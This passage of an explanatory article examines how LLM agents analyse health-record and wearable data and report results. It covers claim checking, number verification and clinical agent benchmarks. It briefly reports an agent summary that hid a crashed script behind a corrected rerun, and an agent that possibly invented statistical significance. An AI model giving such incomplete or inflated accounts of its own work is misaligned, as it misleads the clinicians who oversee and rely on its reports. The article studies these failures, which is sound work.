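The agent's program could also fail to follow a good plan. The agent's most detailed plan, in the second Cowork run with prompt B, excluded the injection count, but the program it then wrote included the count.

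The published analysis used to check the agent's answers has flaws. Wu and colleagues later tested it and found that several variables violated an assumption of the Cox model, and that the original program had not accounted for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent repeated these flaws without checking for them.

### Text that matches the log and text that is true

Wu and colleagues asked for two kinds of text. The first was a result summary, which they compared line by line with the execution log (the record of what the program printed). The numbers in the summary nearly always matched the log, including when the log was wrong. One Chat run defined the group for the second outcome incorrectly, and its summary accurately described that incorrect group.

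The model reported its computed results rather than remembered ones. Its summaries gave the 5,794 eyes that its program had counted, although in separate sessions it could recall the published figure of 5,978. One summary, however, misled readers about the source of its results. It reported a corrected rerun without mentioning that the agent's script had crashed.

A summary can also be accurate but easy to misread. The hazard ratio of 1.075 in the Code runs was per letter of starting vision, but eye specialists usually report it per five letters, which gives about 1.44 (1.075 to the fifth power). A reader who assumed the usual scale would think starting vision mattered much less than it did.

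The second kind of text was a narrative summary, written like the conclusions of a paper. A clinician compared 17 of these summaries with the published study. Eight were satisfactory on every criterion, seven had minor issues and two had clinically meaningful errors. One minor issue was the phrase "independent treatment-level effect", which comes close to claiming that a drug caused the difference.

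In one of the two serious errors, the agent reported that the choice of drug affected how soon eyes reached 70 letters and concluded that aflibercept was superior. The published study found no such effect. Wu and colleagues think the agent either invented the statistical significance or overinterpreted the result. The other error came from the run with the inflated concordance, where the program produced a hazard ratio in the wrong direction. The agent wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision. It noted that the result was odd but explained it away instead of checking the program.

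These two errors need different checks. If the log showed no significant drug effect, comparing the text with the log would catch the false claim about aflibercept. It would not catch the claim about starting vision, because that text accurately reported an output that was itself wrong.

This was one agent on one carefully cleaned dataset, so the exact counts may not carry over to other systems. But *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar gap with ChatGPT. In one test, the system wrote ten papers and got the analysis right in all of them, but misinterpreted it in two.

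### Filling in the numbers from variables

The most direct way to prevent misquoted numbers is to stop the model from typing them. The program saves each result under a name, a developer writes a sentence with slots, and the software fills the slots:

```
result = {"rise": 0.4027, "peak": 1.4027, "unit": "mg/dL", "hours": 36}
text = ("Creatinine rose by {rise:.2f} {unit} in {hours} hours, "
        "to {peak:.2f} {unit}.")
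print(text.format(**result))
```

It prints:

```
Creatinine rose by 0.40 mg/dL in 36 hours, to 1.40 mg/dL.
```

A template can carry the program's results into the answer by copying the numbers and units into slots. This works well for questions that users ask often, but nobody can write a template for every possible answer. If the model chooses which results go in the slots, some of the risk of hallucination returns.

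Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, measured how much. They had Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write reports from fixed statistical results, some from brain-scan studies and some from clinical trials. In their template method, the model selected the findings and the software printed them. They also tested "claim-locked" reporting, in which software fixes each claim before the model writes anything. For the invented patient, a locked claim could look like this:

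```
claim:        creatinine rise within 48 hours
value:        0.40 mg/dL in 36 h
direction:    up
source:       line 1 of the program's output
allowed:      "meets the 48-hour criterion"
not allowed:  any statement about the cause
```

The software prints the value and direction, and the model adds only the connecting sentences. The table shows how much the numbers in repeated brain-scan reports overlapped, and how often trial reports that stated a clear direction gave the opposite of what the trial found, such as an increase instead of a decrease.

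| Method | Overlap of numbers between repeated reports | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Model writes, then checks its draft | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Template, with findings chosen by the model | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Locked claims | 98.5% | 0% |

The template made the numbers more consistent but did not reduce reversals of direction. It produced 17 reversals in 120 reports, compared with 14 with free writing, a difference small enough to be chance. Locked claims did much better, largely by design, because the software copied the direction from the evidence it received. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect direction in that evidence would go straight into the report. Reports with high overlap agree with one another but could all be wrong.

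### Checking each number against a query result

When a fixed sentence would be too restrictive, the model can write freely and the software can check the numbers before the user sees them. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes one way to do this:

1. The system stores each retrieved value with an identifier, its unit, its date and what it measures.
2. The model attaches an identifier to each number it writes.
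3. The display software looks up the stored value and compares the two.
4. It marks the number as verified if they match. A number that has no identifier or fails the comparison gets no such mark.

Because the display software adds the mark, the model cannot create one by writing "verified". The developer chooses how close the match has to be. The rule can require equality, allow rounding or accept a margin of error. With a margin, a number x matches a stored value v if

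```
|x - v| ≤ max(δ, ρ·|v|)
```

where δ is a fixed amount and ρ is a share of the stored value. If the stored creatinine is 1.4027 mg/dL, "1.40" fails the test of equality but passes if the rule allows rounding to two decimals. Solatorio suggests equality for drug doses.

The margin has to suit the measurement. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) scored its agent's answers with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02. These values are reasonable for a heart rate of 70, but for a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL they would accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5, even though a rise of 0.3 is enough to indicate kidney injury.

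HiMe is an agent that runs on a person's own computer and answers questions about data from their watch. Before it sends a message, a "fact verifier" looks at which tools the agent used and compares each reported number with the matching query result. It then saves the evidence with a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so that later changes are detectable. The user can open the evidence with a "show evidence" button.

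Ifargan and colleagues' system traces numbers in research papers back through more steps. A reader can click on a number to see the formula behind it, then the table its inputs came from, then the output file, and then the lines of code that produced the file. A hospital could use the same kind of links to let a doctor trace "0.40 mg/dL" back to the two creatinine results it was calculated from.

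Liu and colleagues did not compare HiMe with and without its verifier, so the number of errors the verifier prevents is unknown. They did measure how often 22 models gave a number without running a query for it. The rate was zero for 17 of them and 47% for the worst, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. But one of the 17, Qwen3-30b-a3b, answered only 36% of the data questions correctly, even though it ran a query for every number it gave.

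A number check also ignores the words around the number. "Creatinine fell to 1.40 mg/dL" would pass, even though creatinine rose.

### Checking one claim at a time

To check the words as well, software can split the text into single claims and compare each with the record. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, do this without a language model as judge. They write each claim as four parts:

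```
p = (entity, attribute, value, time)
```

The software splits each claim into parts, so "Creatinine was 1.40 mg/dL on the evening of day 3" becomes (creatinine, measurement, 1.40 mg/dL, day 3 evening). It splits the patient's record in the same way and finds the entry closest in meaning to each claim. It then applies six checks, including whether the numbers and units agree, whether the claim and the entry contradict each other, and whether events are in the right order. A claim that fails any check gets the label "not supported".

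The researchers tested this on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries of MIMIC-III patients. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| | Software accepted the claim | Software flagged the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Record supports it | 2,340 | 502 |
| Record does not support it | 288 | 656 |

About 75% of all the claims had support in the record, compared with 89% of those the software accepted. The check therefore helps, but it let through 288 of the 944 unsupported claims (31%). It also created work for reviewers, because 43% of the claims it flagged had support, and it does not suggest corrections.

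Zeba and colleagues report that removing the check on numbers hurt performance most, lowering precision from 0.89 to 0.75 and recall from 0.82 to 0.66. The fall in recall is hard to explain. A claim has to pass every check, so with one check removed, the software should accept at least as many supported claims as before. The ranking of the six checks is therefore weak evidence of which matters most.

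VeriFact, a system built by Chung and colleagues, uses a language model to judge each claim against related statements from the patient's notes. It caught the false reason for the breathing tube. On claims from 100 patients' hospital summaries, it agreed with the clinicians' final verdict up to 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best agreement between individual clinicians. However, most claims were easy to confirm. Among claims in model-written summaries that at least one of three clinicians marked as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, so their final verdict is itself uncertain for the claims that matter most.

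Splitting a text into separate facts can also lose the connections between them. Fan and colleagues describe a report that reused the right numbers from a trial but reversed its result. The report still got a perfect score from FActScore, an automatic measure of how many facts in a text have support.

Zeba's and Chung's teams tested summaries of clinical records, but neither measured how well claim checking catches errors in answers based on a program's output. That output may contain values that appear nowhere in the record. For example, no table lists a creatinine rise of 0.40 mg/dL, so the software would have to find two creatinine results, convert their units and subtract to check it.

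### When the answer matches a wrong output

Suppose the model reports the output of the faulty kidney-injury program, which drops the result in µmol/L, and writes, "The largest rise within 48 hours was 0.2 mg/dL, which does not meet the criterion." A template would produce the same sentence. A number check would find 0.2 in the output and mark it as verified, and a claim check against the output would find the whole sentence supported, even though the patient has a kidney injury.

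A second model is unlikely to catch a false answer if it sees only the same tool output. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied this in a research assistant for a historical archive. One tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 documents matched, because it never fetched more than 20. Jeffries gave three models false answers based on this and two other kinds of misleading output. The models accepted the answers 90 times out of 90, but rejected them every time when the output stated its limits. For a fourth kind, in which the output did not make clear what an identification number referred to, better wording made little difference.

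Jeffries also used 46 false answers that agents had written to test whether the verifiers needed better instructions or better information. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifier about correctness helped only once it had the facts to judge it. For the faulty kidney program, the missing fact is the fourth creatinine result. If the program prints its row counts next to its conclusion, a person or model can see that it left out a result and object without reading the code. The written answer should also include these counts, because a doctor who sees "based on 3 of 4 results" has a reason to ask about the fourth.

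Printing the numbers of eyes and intervals would have revealed two of the errors at Moorfields to someone who knew what to expect, but not the error in the injection count, which was in the formula itself. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that an expert compare the formula with the plan line by line, even when the summary matches the log.

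## Applying a computed result to one patient

A program can calculate the right number, the model can report it accurately, and the advice that follows can still be wrong for the patient. The invented patient's creatinine reached 1.40 mg/dL on the evening of day 3. How worrying that is depends on his normal level, and his record has two candidates: 0.9 from his first morning in hospital and 1.3 from a clinic visit five months earlier. This program compares the evening result with both:

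```
peak = 124 / 88.4
baselines = {"lowest hospital value": 0.9, "clinic value": 1.3}
for name, value in baselines.items():
    print(f"{peak / value:.2f} times the {name}")
```

It prints:

```
1.56 times the lowest hospital value
1.08 times the clinic value
```

The patient is above the 1.5-times criterion for acute kidney injury with the hospital baseline but far below it with the clinic baseline. He meets the 48-hour criterion either way, but the choice of baseline affects how a doctor would interpret the rise.

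Suppose again that he is a man of 60. If his creatinine is normally 0.9, his usual eGFR is about 98, so his kidneys normally work well and something has recently gone wrong. If it is normally 1.3, his usual eGFR is 63, so he is close to his usual level, and the doctor also has to explain why the earlier hospital values were so low.

### Choosing the baseline

There are several possible reasons why the hospital values started below the clinic value:

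| Possible reason | What it means for the baseline | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids diluted his blood | 1.3 may still be his normal level | Fluid charts and daily weights |
| He lost muscle after the clinic visit, so his body makes less creatinine | 1.3 is out of date, and 0.9 makes his kidneys look better than they are | Weight history and a cystatin C test, which depends less on muscle |
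| He was dehydrated at the clinic | 0.9 may be his normal level | Older results and the clinic's notes |

All three of these reasons fit the five creatinine results, so no calculation on those results can distinguish between them, and the agent has to look for other evidence. *PhysicianBench* tests, among other skills, whether an agent notices when a patient's eGFR based on creatinine disagrees with the one based on cystatin C.

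It is safer to report both ratios, with the date and place of each baseline, and let a clinician judge which one applies. A hospital could instead set a fixed rule, such as always using the latest clinic result, but the program's output would then be consistent and still wrong for a patient who was dehydrated at the clinic.

*CHORAL* (2026), a system that makes forecasts from data that patients generate themselves, follows a similar approach. One of its agents compares a measurement with both a recent and a stable baseline. It also looks at up to five earlier periods to find when the change began, how long it has lasted and what happened to the patient's symptoms after similar changes. This agent makes no forecasts, and if it finds no evidence, it returns the query as unresolved.

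### Facts missing from the tables

A computed result may be wrong for a patient if a relevant fact appears only in a doctor's note. One task in *PhysicianBench* is to calculate the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. High blood pressure adds one point. If a doctor mentioned a patient's high blood pressure only in a note, a program that reads diagnosis codes will return a score one point too low, even though it added the points correctly.

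Other facts never enter the record. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRA, an agent that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. The researchers built its test cases from MIMIC-IV and acknowledge that the original doctors may have based some decisions on unrecorded details of their conversations with patients. They also removed a very small number of cases whose main evidence was missing, for example because another hospital had done the scan. This made the test fairer, but a working hospital has to treat such patients too.

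An agent can fill some gaps by asking the patient, but current models are much worse at this than at searching a record. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested 14 models that could do both. The models scored between 59% and 78% on requests that needed only the record, but between 29% and 51% on requests that involved interviewing the patient, an average drop of 26.4 points.

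That test may understate the problem, because the researchers prepared the simulated patients' replies in advance from the same hospital records. A real patient might mention taking ibuprofen for a week before coming to the hospital, which could explain a kidney injury. If nobody recorded the ibuprofen, the simulated patient can't mention it.

### Trends from a few results

A program can fit a straight line through any two results taken at different times, even if the slope means very little. These are the slopes for the invented patient, with the clinic visit placed 150 days before admission:

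| Results used | Slope of the best-fitting line |
|---|---|
| First three hospital results | Up 0.10 mg/dL a day |
| All four hospital results | Up 0.18 mg/dL a day |
| All four hospital results and the clinic result | Down 0.04 mg/dL a month |

All three slopes are correct, but a model given only the last one might report to the doctor that the patient's kidneys are slowly improving. That line slopes down because the five months begin with one high value and end with four mostly lower ones. The slope of the four hospital results is not a forecast either. Extending that line by another month would put his creatinine at about 6.7 mg/dL.

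*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes risk, guards against some of these errors. For each measurement, a program compares the earliest and latest values from the past year and ignores differences within a tolerance set for that measurement. It then assigns a label such as "stable", "rising" or "insufficient_data". The model that writes the report must copy the program's summary word for word, so it cannot report a trend that the program did not find.

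This rule suits diabetes risk, which changes slowly. It would fail for the invented patient, whose earliest and latest creatinine values are 1.3 and 1.40 mg/dL. With a tolerance of 0.2 mg/dL, the program would label his creatinine "stable" on the evening of his kidney injury.

The timing of tests also matters, because doctors order more of them when a patient is ill. Four of the invented patient's five results come from 60 hours in hospital, and the other comes from a clinic. The average of all five is 1.14 mg/dL, which mostly reflects those 60 hours rather than the preceding five months. The laboratory tested him twice on day 3, perhaps because somebody was already worried. A person who feels well for five months may have no results from that time, so a record overstates how often the patient was ill.

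The MIRA study shows how earlier doctors' decisions limit what an agent can learn. When MIRA requested a test that the original doctors had not ordered, the software returned "N/A", as it did in one example for D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out clots. An agent that takes "N/A" to mean "normal" makes the same mistake as the model that assumed a normal troponin when it calculated the HEART score. An agent that receives a CT report it requested also learns that the original doctors thought a scan was worthwhile. Ferber and colleagues add that some blood results may be in the record only because they belong to a routine panel, so a result does not always mean that a doctor suspected something.

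### From a group to one person

A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 100 of every 1,000 people to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the event. It can meet this standard for everyone together and still be wrong for each subgroup, as in this invented example:

| | People | Predicted risk | People who had the event | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 800 | 10% | 56 | 7% |
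| With diabetes | 200 | 10% | 44 | 22% |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **10%** | **100** | **10%** |

A program that applies the score correctly will calculate a 10% risk for a patient with diabetes, less than half the true figure for that group. Finding the error requires outcome data from similar patients, which one person's record cannot provide. A score can also mislead when it is applied to a patient it was not designed for, as with the ineligible emergency patients in the Yale test of AgentMD's calculators.

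A probability also depends on how common the disease is where the patient comes from. Of MIRA's 574 test cases, 148 (26%) had appendicitis, because Ferber and colleagues selected patients with one of eight diagnoses. Suppose that a certain finding is five times as likely in people with appendicitis as in people without it. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

```
odds after the finding = odds before × 5
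```

Among MIRA's cases, the finding raises the probability of appendicitis from 26% to 63%. In a clinic where 5% of patients with stomach pain have appendicitis, it raises the probability to only 21%. An agent that learned from the selected cases could therefore diagnose appendicitis too often in the clinic, even if it interprets the finding correctly.

The record may contain too little information to predict some outcomes usefully, as the weak scores for predicting death and disease in *EHRStruct* suggested.

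### Associations and treatment effects

People often want to know how two things in their data are related. In *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, Merrill, Paruchuri et al. (2024) collected questions that colleagues at Google would ask about their own smartwatch data. In a test set of 172, the largest category was correlation, with 40 questions such as how sleep duration relates to daily steps. A program can calculate that correlation exactly, but the result doesn't show that walking more would make the person sleep longer, because something else, such as an illness, could reduce both.

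The researchers used the questions to test PHIA, an agent that analyses wearable data with Python and searches the web. In one example, a user asked how to feel more awake during the day. PHIA calculated that the user slept 446 minutes a night on average, and less than seven hours on 30% of nights. It suggested more sleep and regular exercise. This is reasonable general advice, but its program did not check whether the user was more tired after short nights. If anaemia were causing the tiredness, the sleep figures would still be correct, but the advice would not treat the cause.

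Mistaking an association for an effect is more dangerous when it concerns a treatment. In the Moorfields eye data, more injections went with slower improvement. A patient who learned this might ask for fewer injections, but the slow improvement may have led doctors to give more of them. Doctors also tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so people who receive a stronger drug can do worse than others even if it helps them. A program can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked very ill.

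### What the patient wants

Even with a correct estimate of a treatment's effect, whether a patient should have it depends partly on what the patient values. Blood thinners reduce the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation but make serious bleeding more likely. Two people with the same CHA₂DS₂-VASc score can reasonably choose differently if one fears a stroke more and the other fears bleeding more. People's goals also differ. Merrill and colleagues point out that a good answer to "How can I improve my fitness?" could recommend either endurance or strength training. Heart rate data may show that a person is unfit, but they don't show which kind of fitness the person cares about.

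Tests of agents rarely cover such choices. *PhysicianBench* includes decisions about blood thinners but leaves shared decision-making with patients to future versions. An agent could therefore get full marks for a treatment plan that the patient would refuse.

### Systems that compute first and interpret afterwards

PHIA shows how much a system gains by leaving calculations to code. Merrill and colleagues wrote 4,000 questions with a single correct answer, such as a person's average number of steps over the past week. The questions were about four synthetic users, whose data came from a model trained on data from 30,000 real users. An answer had to match the correct value to two decimal places.

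| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model reads the table as text | 22% |
| Model writes one program | 74% |
| PHIA (plans, runs code and revises) | 84% |

Writing a program raised accuracy by 52 points, and the ability to work in steps added another 10. PHIA and the one-program method both used Gemini Ultra 1.0, which is now very old. Newer models are much better at answering without code, as *WearableQA* showed, so the 52-point gap is probably out of date.

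The evidence on advice is weaker. Twelve people familiar with sleep and fitness data rated answers to the 172 open-ended questions. PHIA scored 68 out of 100 for overall reasoning, compared with 52 for the one-program method. The raters judged 83% of PHIA's answers acceptable or better and over 99% harmless.

PHIA had no clear advantage in personalisation. In interviews, raters said they counted an answer as personal if it mentioned the user's numbers. By that standard, an answer that quotes the user's step count is personal even if its advice doesn't suit them. Raters also found it hard to judge advice without knowing the user's habits and circumstances. No health experts checked the recommendations, so the study gives much stronger evidence for PHIA's calculations than for its advice.

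Deng, Zhong and Xu (2026), in *COTCAgent*, use a similar division of labour for health records that cover a long period. Their system works in three steps:

1. It converts a plan for analysing the record into code, which calculates trends and reports them in a standard form.
2. It compares the patient's symptoms and trends with a knowledge base that links them to diseases, and gives each disease a weighted score.
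3. It asks a limited number of standard questions to fill in missing evidence, and updates the scores.

This prevents the model from reporting a trend that the text only seems to imply, which Deng and colleagues describe as a common error. But the baseline problem remains. For the invented patient, the code in the first step could show creatinine rising or falling, depending on whether it includes the clinic value, and that choice would also affect the disease scores.

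Deng and colleagues report that their system, using the medical model Baichuan-M2, ranked the correct answer first in 90.47% of cases in a dataset they built (top-1 accuracy). This result is for the complete system, so finding out how much the code contributes would require testing the same system without the code.

Results on a dataset built by a system's developers may also not hold at other hospitals. If the developers used the same links between symptoms and diseases to build both the cases and the knowledge base, the score would partly measure how well the cases match the knowledge base.

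The system scored 70.41% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that other researchers created. This test is more independent, but it grades written answers and does not require a model to search a health record, so it gives little information about whether the calculated trends are useful. Neither figure measures whether the advice that follows a correct diagnosis suits the patient.

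### Judgement in longer clinical tasks

*PhysicianBench* (May 2026) comes closer to a doctor's work. Its 100 tasks are based on real cases at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. An agent has to search the patient's record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write a note, and a task takes 27 tool calls on average. Eleven physicians helped review the tasks. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, such as finding a test result or choosing a suitable drug, and an agent has to pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it.

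The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. The failed checkpoints were distributed as follows:

| Type of checkpoint | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
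| Placing orders | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% |

Clinical reasoning caused about four times as many failures as retrieval. But this category includes calculating clinical scores as well as choosing a diagnosis or treatment, so the share due to judgement alone is unknown. The agents could search the record, place orders and write files, but they had no code interpreter, so some of the reasoning failures could be arithmetic errors that code would have prevented. Each category's share of failures also depends on how many checkpoints of that type the benchmark contains, so it is not a failure rate.

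The researchers examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a required detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In most of the failures in placing orders, the agent described the right order in its note but never placed it.

Some apparent failures of judgement may start when a model gets the patient's data wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a certain type of acid-reducing drug, although the record listed pantoprazole, a drug of that type. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was more likely to report what the record contained. The researchers concluded that the two models had similar clinical reasoning ability but that GPT-5.5 applied it more consistently.

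Treatment planning was harder than diagnosis. Apart from GPT-5.5, the best score was 23.5% on treatment planning and 43.6% on diagnosis. This fits the distinction between a correct result and good advice, since a treatment plan must account for the patient's other illnesses and drugs.

Du and colleagues' test, PhysAssistBench (June 2026), has shorter tasks but adds a patient to question. It consists of 324 sessions based on MIMIC-IV, in each of which a simulated doctor makes four connected requests. A model marked the answers against a list of criteria and agreed with human markers on about 95% of the criteria in a sample. These are the average scores of the 14 models in English:

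| Type of request | Average score |
|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 82.6% |
| Enter or update something in the record | 76.1% |
| Combine findings with medical knowledge to make a recommendation | 54.9% |
| Gather data from two or more sources | 47.5% |

In PhysAssistBench, gathering data was even harder than clinical reasoning, whereas in *PhysicianBench* retrieval caused the fewest failures. These results are compatible because gathering data in PhysAssistBench can involve interviewing the patient as well as searching the record, while retrieval in *PhysicianBench* involves only the record. The amount of data in the record made little difference to PhysAssistBench scores.

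Du and colleagues give scores by type of request, so their results do not show what share of failures came from poor judgement. A comparison between languages gives a partial answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 23% of the cases where it passed in Chinese but failed on the same request in English, it had searched the record too little in English. The medical question was the same, so a lack of medical knowledge did not cause these failures.

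Failures also add up over a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 met at least 60% of the criteria on 67.7% of single requests in English, but it did so on all four requests in only 23.5% of sessions. If failures were independent, the expected share would be 21%. A doctor who asks four connected questions can therefore expect at least one poor answer in most conversations, even from the most consistent model in the test.

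Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Where agents already do well

MIRA did best at finding out which drugs each patient took at home, a task that depends more on thoroughness than judgement. The software gave the list of these drugs only to the simulated patient, so MIRA and the physicians in the comparison groups had to ask the patient. The table compares the drugs they documented with the list.

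| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Board-certified physicians | 12.5% | 98.9% |
| Physicians of mixed seniority | 18.1% | 99.2% |

The physicians scored this low even though a general instruction such as "continue home medications" counted as a complete list. Ferber and colleagues do not interpret the gap as a lack of skill, because emergency doctors often deal with urgent problems first and leave the full list to nurses, pharmacists or a later visit. MIRA does not face that trade-off, so it is a promising tool for drafting the list.

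A safety review found no clear medication errors by MIRA or the physicians, but it did find some incomplete instructions. For example, MIRA correctly prescribed two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin, together for a patient with a blood clot in the lungs, but did not specify when to stop the enoxaparin. MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians, though only about half as many as the patients' original doctors, and did not systematically order more scans.

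The head of University Hospital Dresden praised MIRA's high diagnostic accuracy and its treatment decisions in line with guidelines, in a statement from the team's own university (TU Dresden, 2026). According to Nature Asia (2026), a study in *Nature* found that another system, AMIE, matched physicians at reasoning about how to manage a disease, and that its plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely. These results suggest that agents can exercise clinical judgement as well as calculate.

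These results come from controlled settings. EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* notes that MIRA was evaluated in a simulated record system and still needs testing with real patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the computational biologist Alfonso Valencia describes both systems as research developments that hospitals do not yet use.

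MIRA's evaluation also does not cover the baseline problem. To imitate a patient who has just arrived, the software returned only the earliest result of each test. For the invented patient, MIRA would have received the creatinine of 0.9 but not the rise to 1.40, so the study does not show how it would choose between 0.9 and 1.3 as his normal level.

Ferber and colleagues suggest that a doctor could review and approve everything the agent drafts before it takes effect. For this to work, the draft has to show the choices behind each number. If it states only that creatinine is "1.56 times baseline", a busy doctor may approve it without learning that using the clinic result would have given 1.08.

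## Testing a system before it is used

A hospital deciding whether to accept one of these systems will usually get an accuracy figure from its developer. One figure is not enough, because it depends heavily on which questions the developer asked. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. Using the same model and table, FD-SCoPE got all 140 questions right in a set that mostly asked for facts about a named trial or for counts, but got 58.9% exactly right in a set of 1,500 questions that each asked for a particular group of trials with particular details.

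### What the best score on EHR-Complex hides

*EHR-Complex* (June 2026) has about 52,000 tasks on the records of 365,000 MIMIC-IV patients. The records span 31 tables and have more than 500 million entries. Its researchers wrote 796 query templates with the help of language models, then filled them with different patients, tests and diagnoses. They set aside 3,915 tasks for testing and the rest for training. An agent has up to 50 turns to run SQL or Python, and its final answer must match the reference answer exactly.

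The best of the 12 models in the main test scored 62.3%. This is an average over 12 categories that count equally, although the smallest has 40 questions and the largest 835. If every question counts equally, the top two models solved 59% and 60%. The scores of one of them, Kimi-K2.5, varied greatly by category:

| Topic | Questions about one patient | Questions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and billing | 92% | 72% |
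| Laboratory tests | 89% | 42% |
| Demographics and hospital stays | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnoses and procedures | 84% | 29% |
| Vital signs | 80% | 27% |
| Medications | 73% | 35% |
| **Average** | **85%** | **40%** |

These averages imply an overall accuracy of 76% at a hospital where four in five questions are about single patients, and 49% at one where four in five are about groups.

The researchers also ran some stronger models to find the hardest questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 65%. In this second test, there were 954 questions that no model solved. Reviewers checked 500 of these and judged 95% valid, so faulty questions explain few of the failures. However, the researchers kept only queries that returned a result, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can recognise a question with no answer.

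### Getting the same question right every time

An agent can answer a question correctly in the morning and incorrectly in the afternoon. The measure pass^k captures this as the share of tasks an agent gets right in all of k independent attempts. If an agent attempts a question n times and c attempts are correct, the estimate for that question is

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With three correct attempts out of four, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, and pass^4 is 0. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

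If an agent has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting a question right four times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

In practice, failures cluster on hard questions, so an agent that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again. An agent might always get 75 of 100 questions right and get each of the other 25 right only one time in five. Its accuracy per attempt would be 80%, but its pass^4, the chance that it gets a question right on all four attempts, would be about 75%. A hospital can't calculate consistency from accuracy, so it has to measure consistency directly.

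*EHR-Complex* tested nine models on 783 tasks, with four runs each. It set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to 0, so the software always took the most likely token. The last two columns below are approximations derived from the published results.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all four | Expected if all questions were equally hard | Wrong on all four |
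|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.3% | 52.7% | 15% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.7% | 49.8% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 58.2% | 43.0% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 26.8% | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 12.2% | 1% | 52% |

Five of the nine models were already below 50% on a single attempt, and only Qwen3.5-397B stayed above 50% over four attempts. It is more useful to look at how consistently a model answers each question. Kimi-K2.5 got about half of the questions right every time, 29% wrong every time, and the remaining 21% right only sometimes, an inconsistency that asking again can expose.

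The results also show that a temperature of 0 does not make an agent repeatable. One likely reason is that tiny rounding differences on a busy server can change which token is ranked most likely, and a single changed token can lead to a different query. Another four runs at a temperature of 0.6 imply a pass^4 of about 47% for Kimi-K2.5 and 53% for Qwen3.5-397B, close to the figures at 0. A hospital should therefore make its repeated runs with the settings it will use in practice.

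Developers may report pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Kimi-K2.5 scored 71% on this measure with four attempts at a temperature of 0.6. A doctor with four different answers would not know which one was right, so pass^k, the share of tasks that all k attempts solve, is the better guide for a hospital.

### Why the agents failed

The researchers classified 3,814 failed runs by Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4.1. The three main types of failure were misunderstanding the question, finding the wrong medical codes and writing faulty SQL logic. The two models failed in different ways:

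- For Kimi-K2.5, misunderstandings caused 37.9% of failures and wrong codes 28.6%.
- For GPT-4.1, faulty SQL logic caused 41.1% of failures and wrong codes 32.1%.

In one misunderstanding, the question asked for patients' last care units, but the agent searched only intensive care units. In a code error, an agent looked up ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents. It found codes from both the ninth and tenth versions of the ICD but used only those from the tenth, so it missed most of the patients. Both programs ran normally despite these errors.

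These shares are estimates. People read more than 50 failures per model to define the categories, and then Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled most of the rest. Gemini scored only 31% on the benchmark, so it may have mislabelled some errors, although people reviewed the uncertain cases.

A hospital can sort the failures in its own test into the same categories. If most failures are misunderstandings, the system should restate the question and let the user correct it. If most are wrong codes, a list of the hospital's own codes may help more than a stronger model.

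### Reworded questions and requests to refuse

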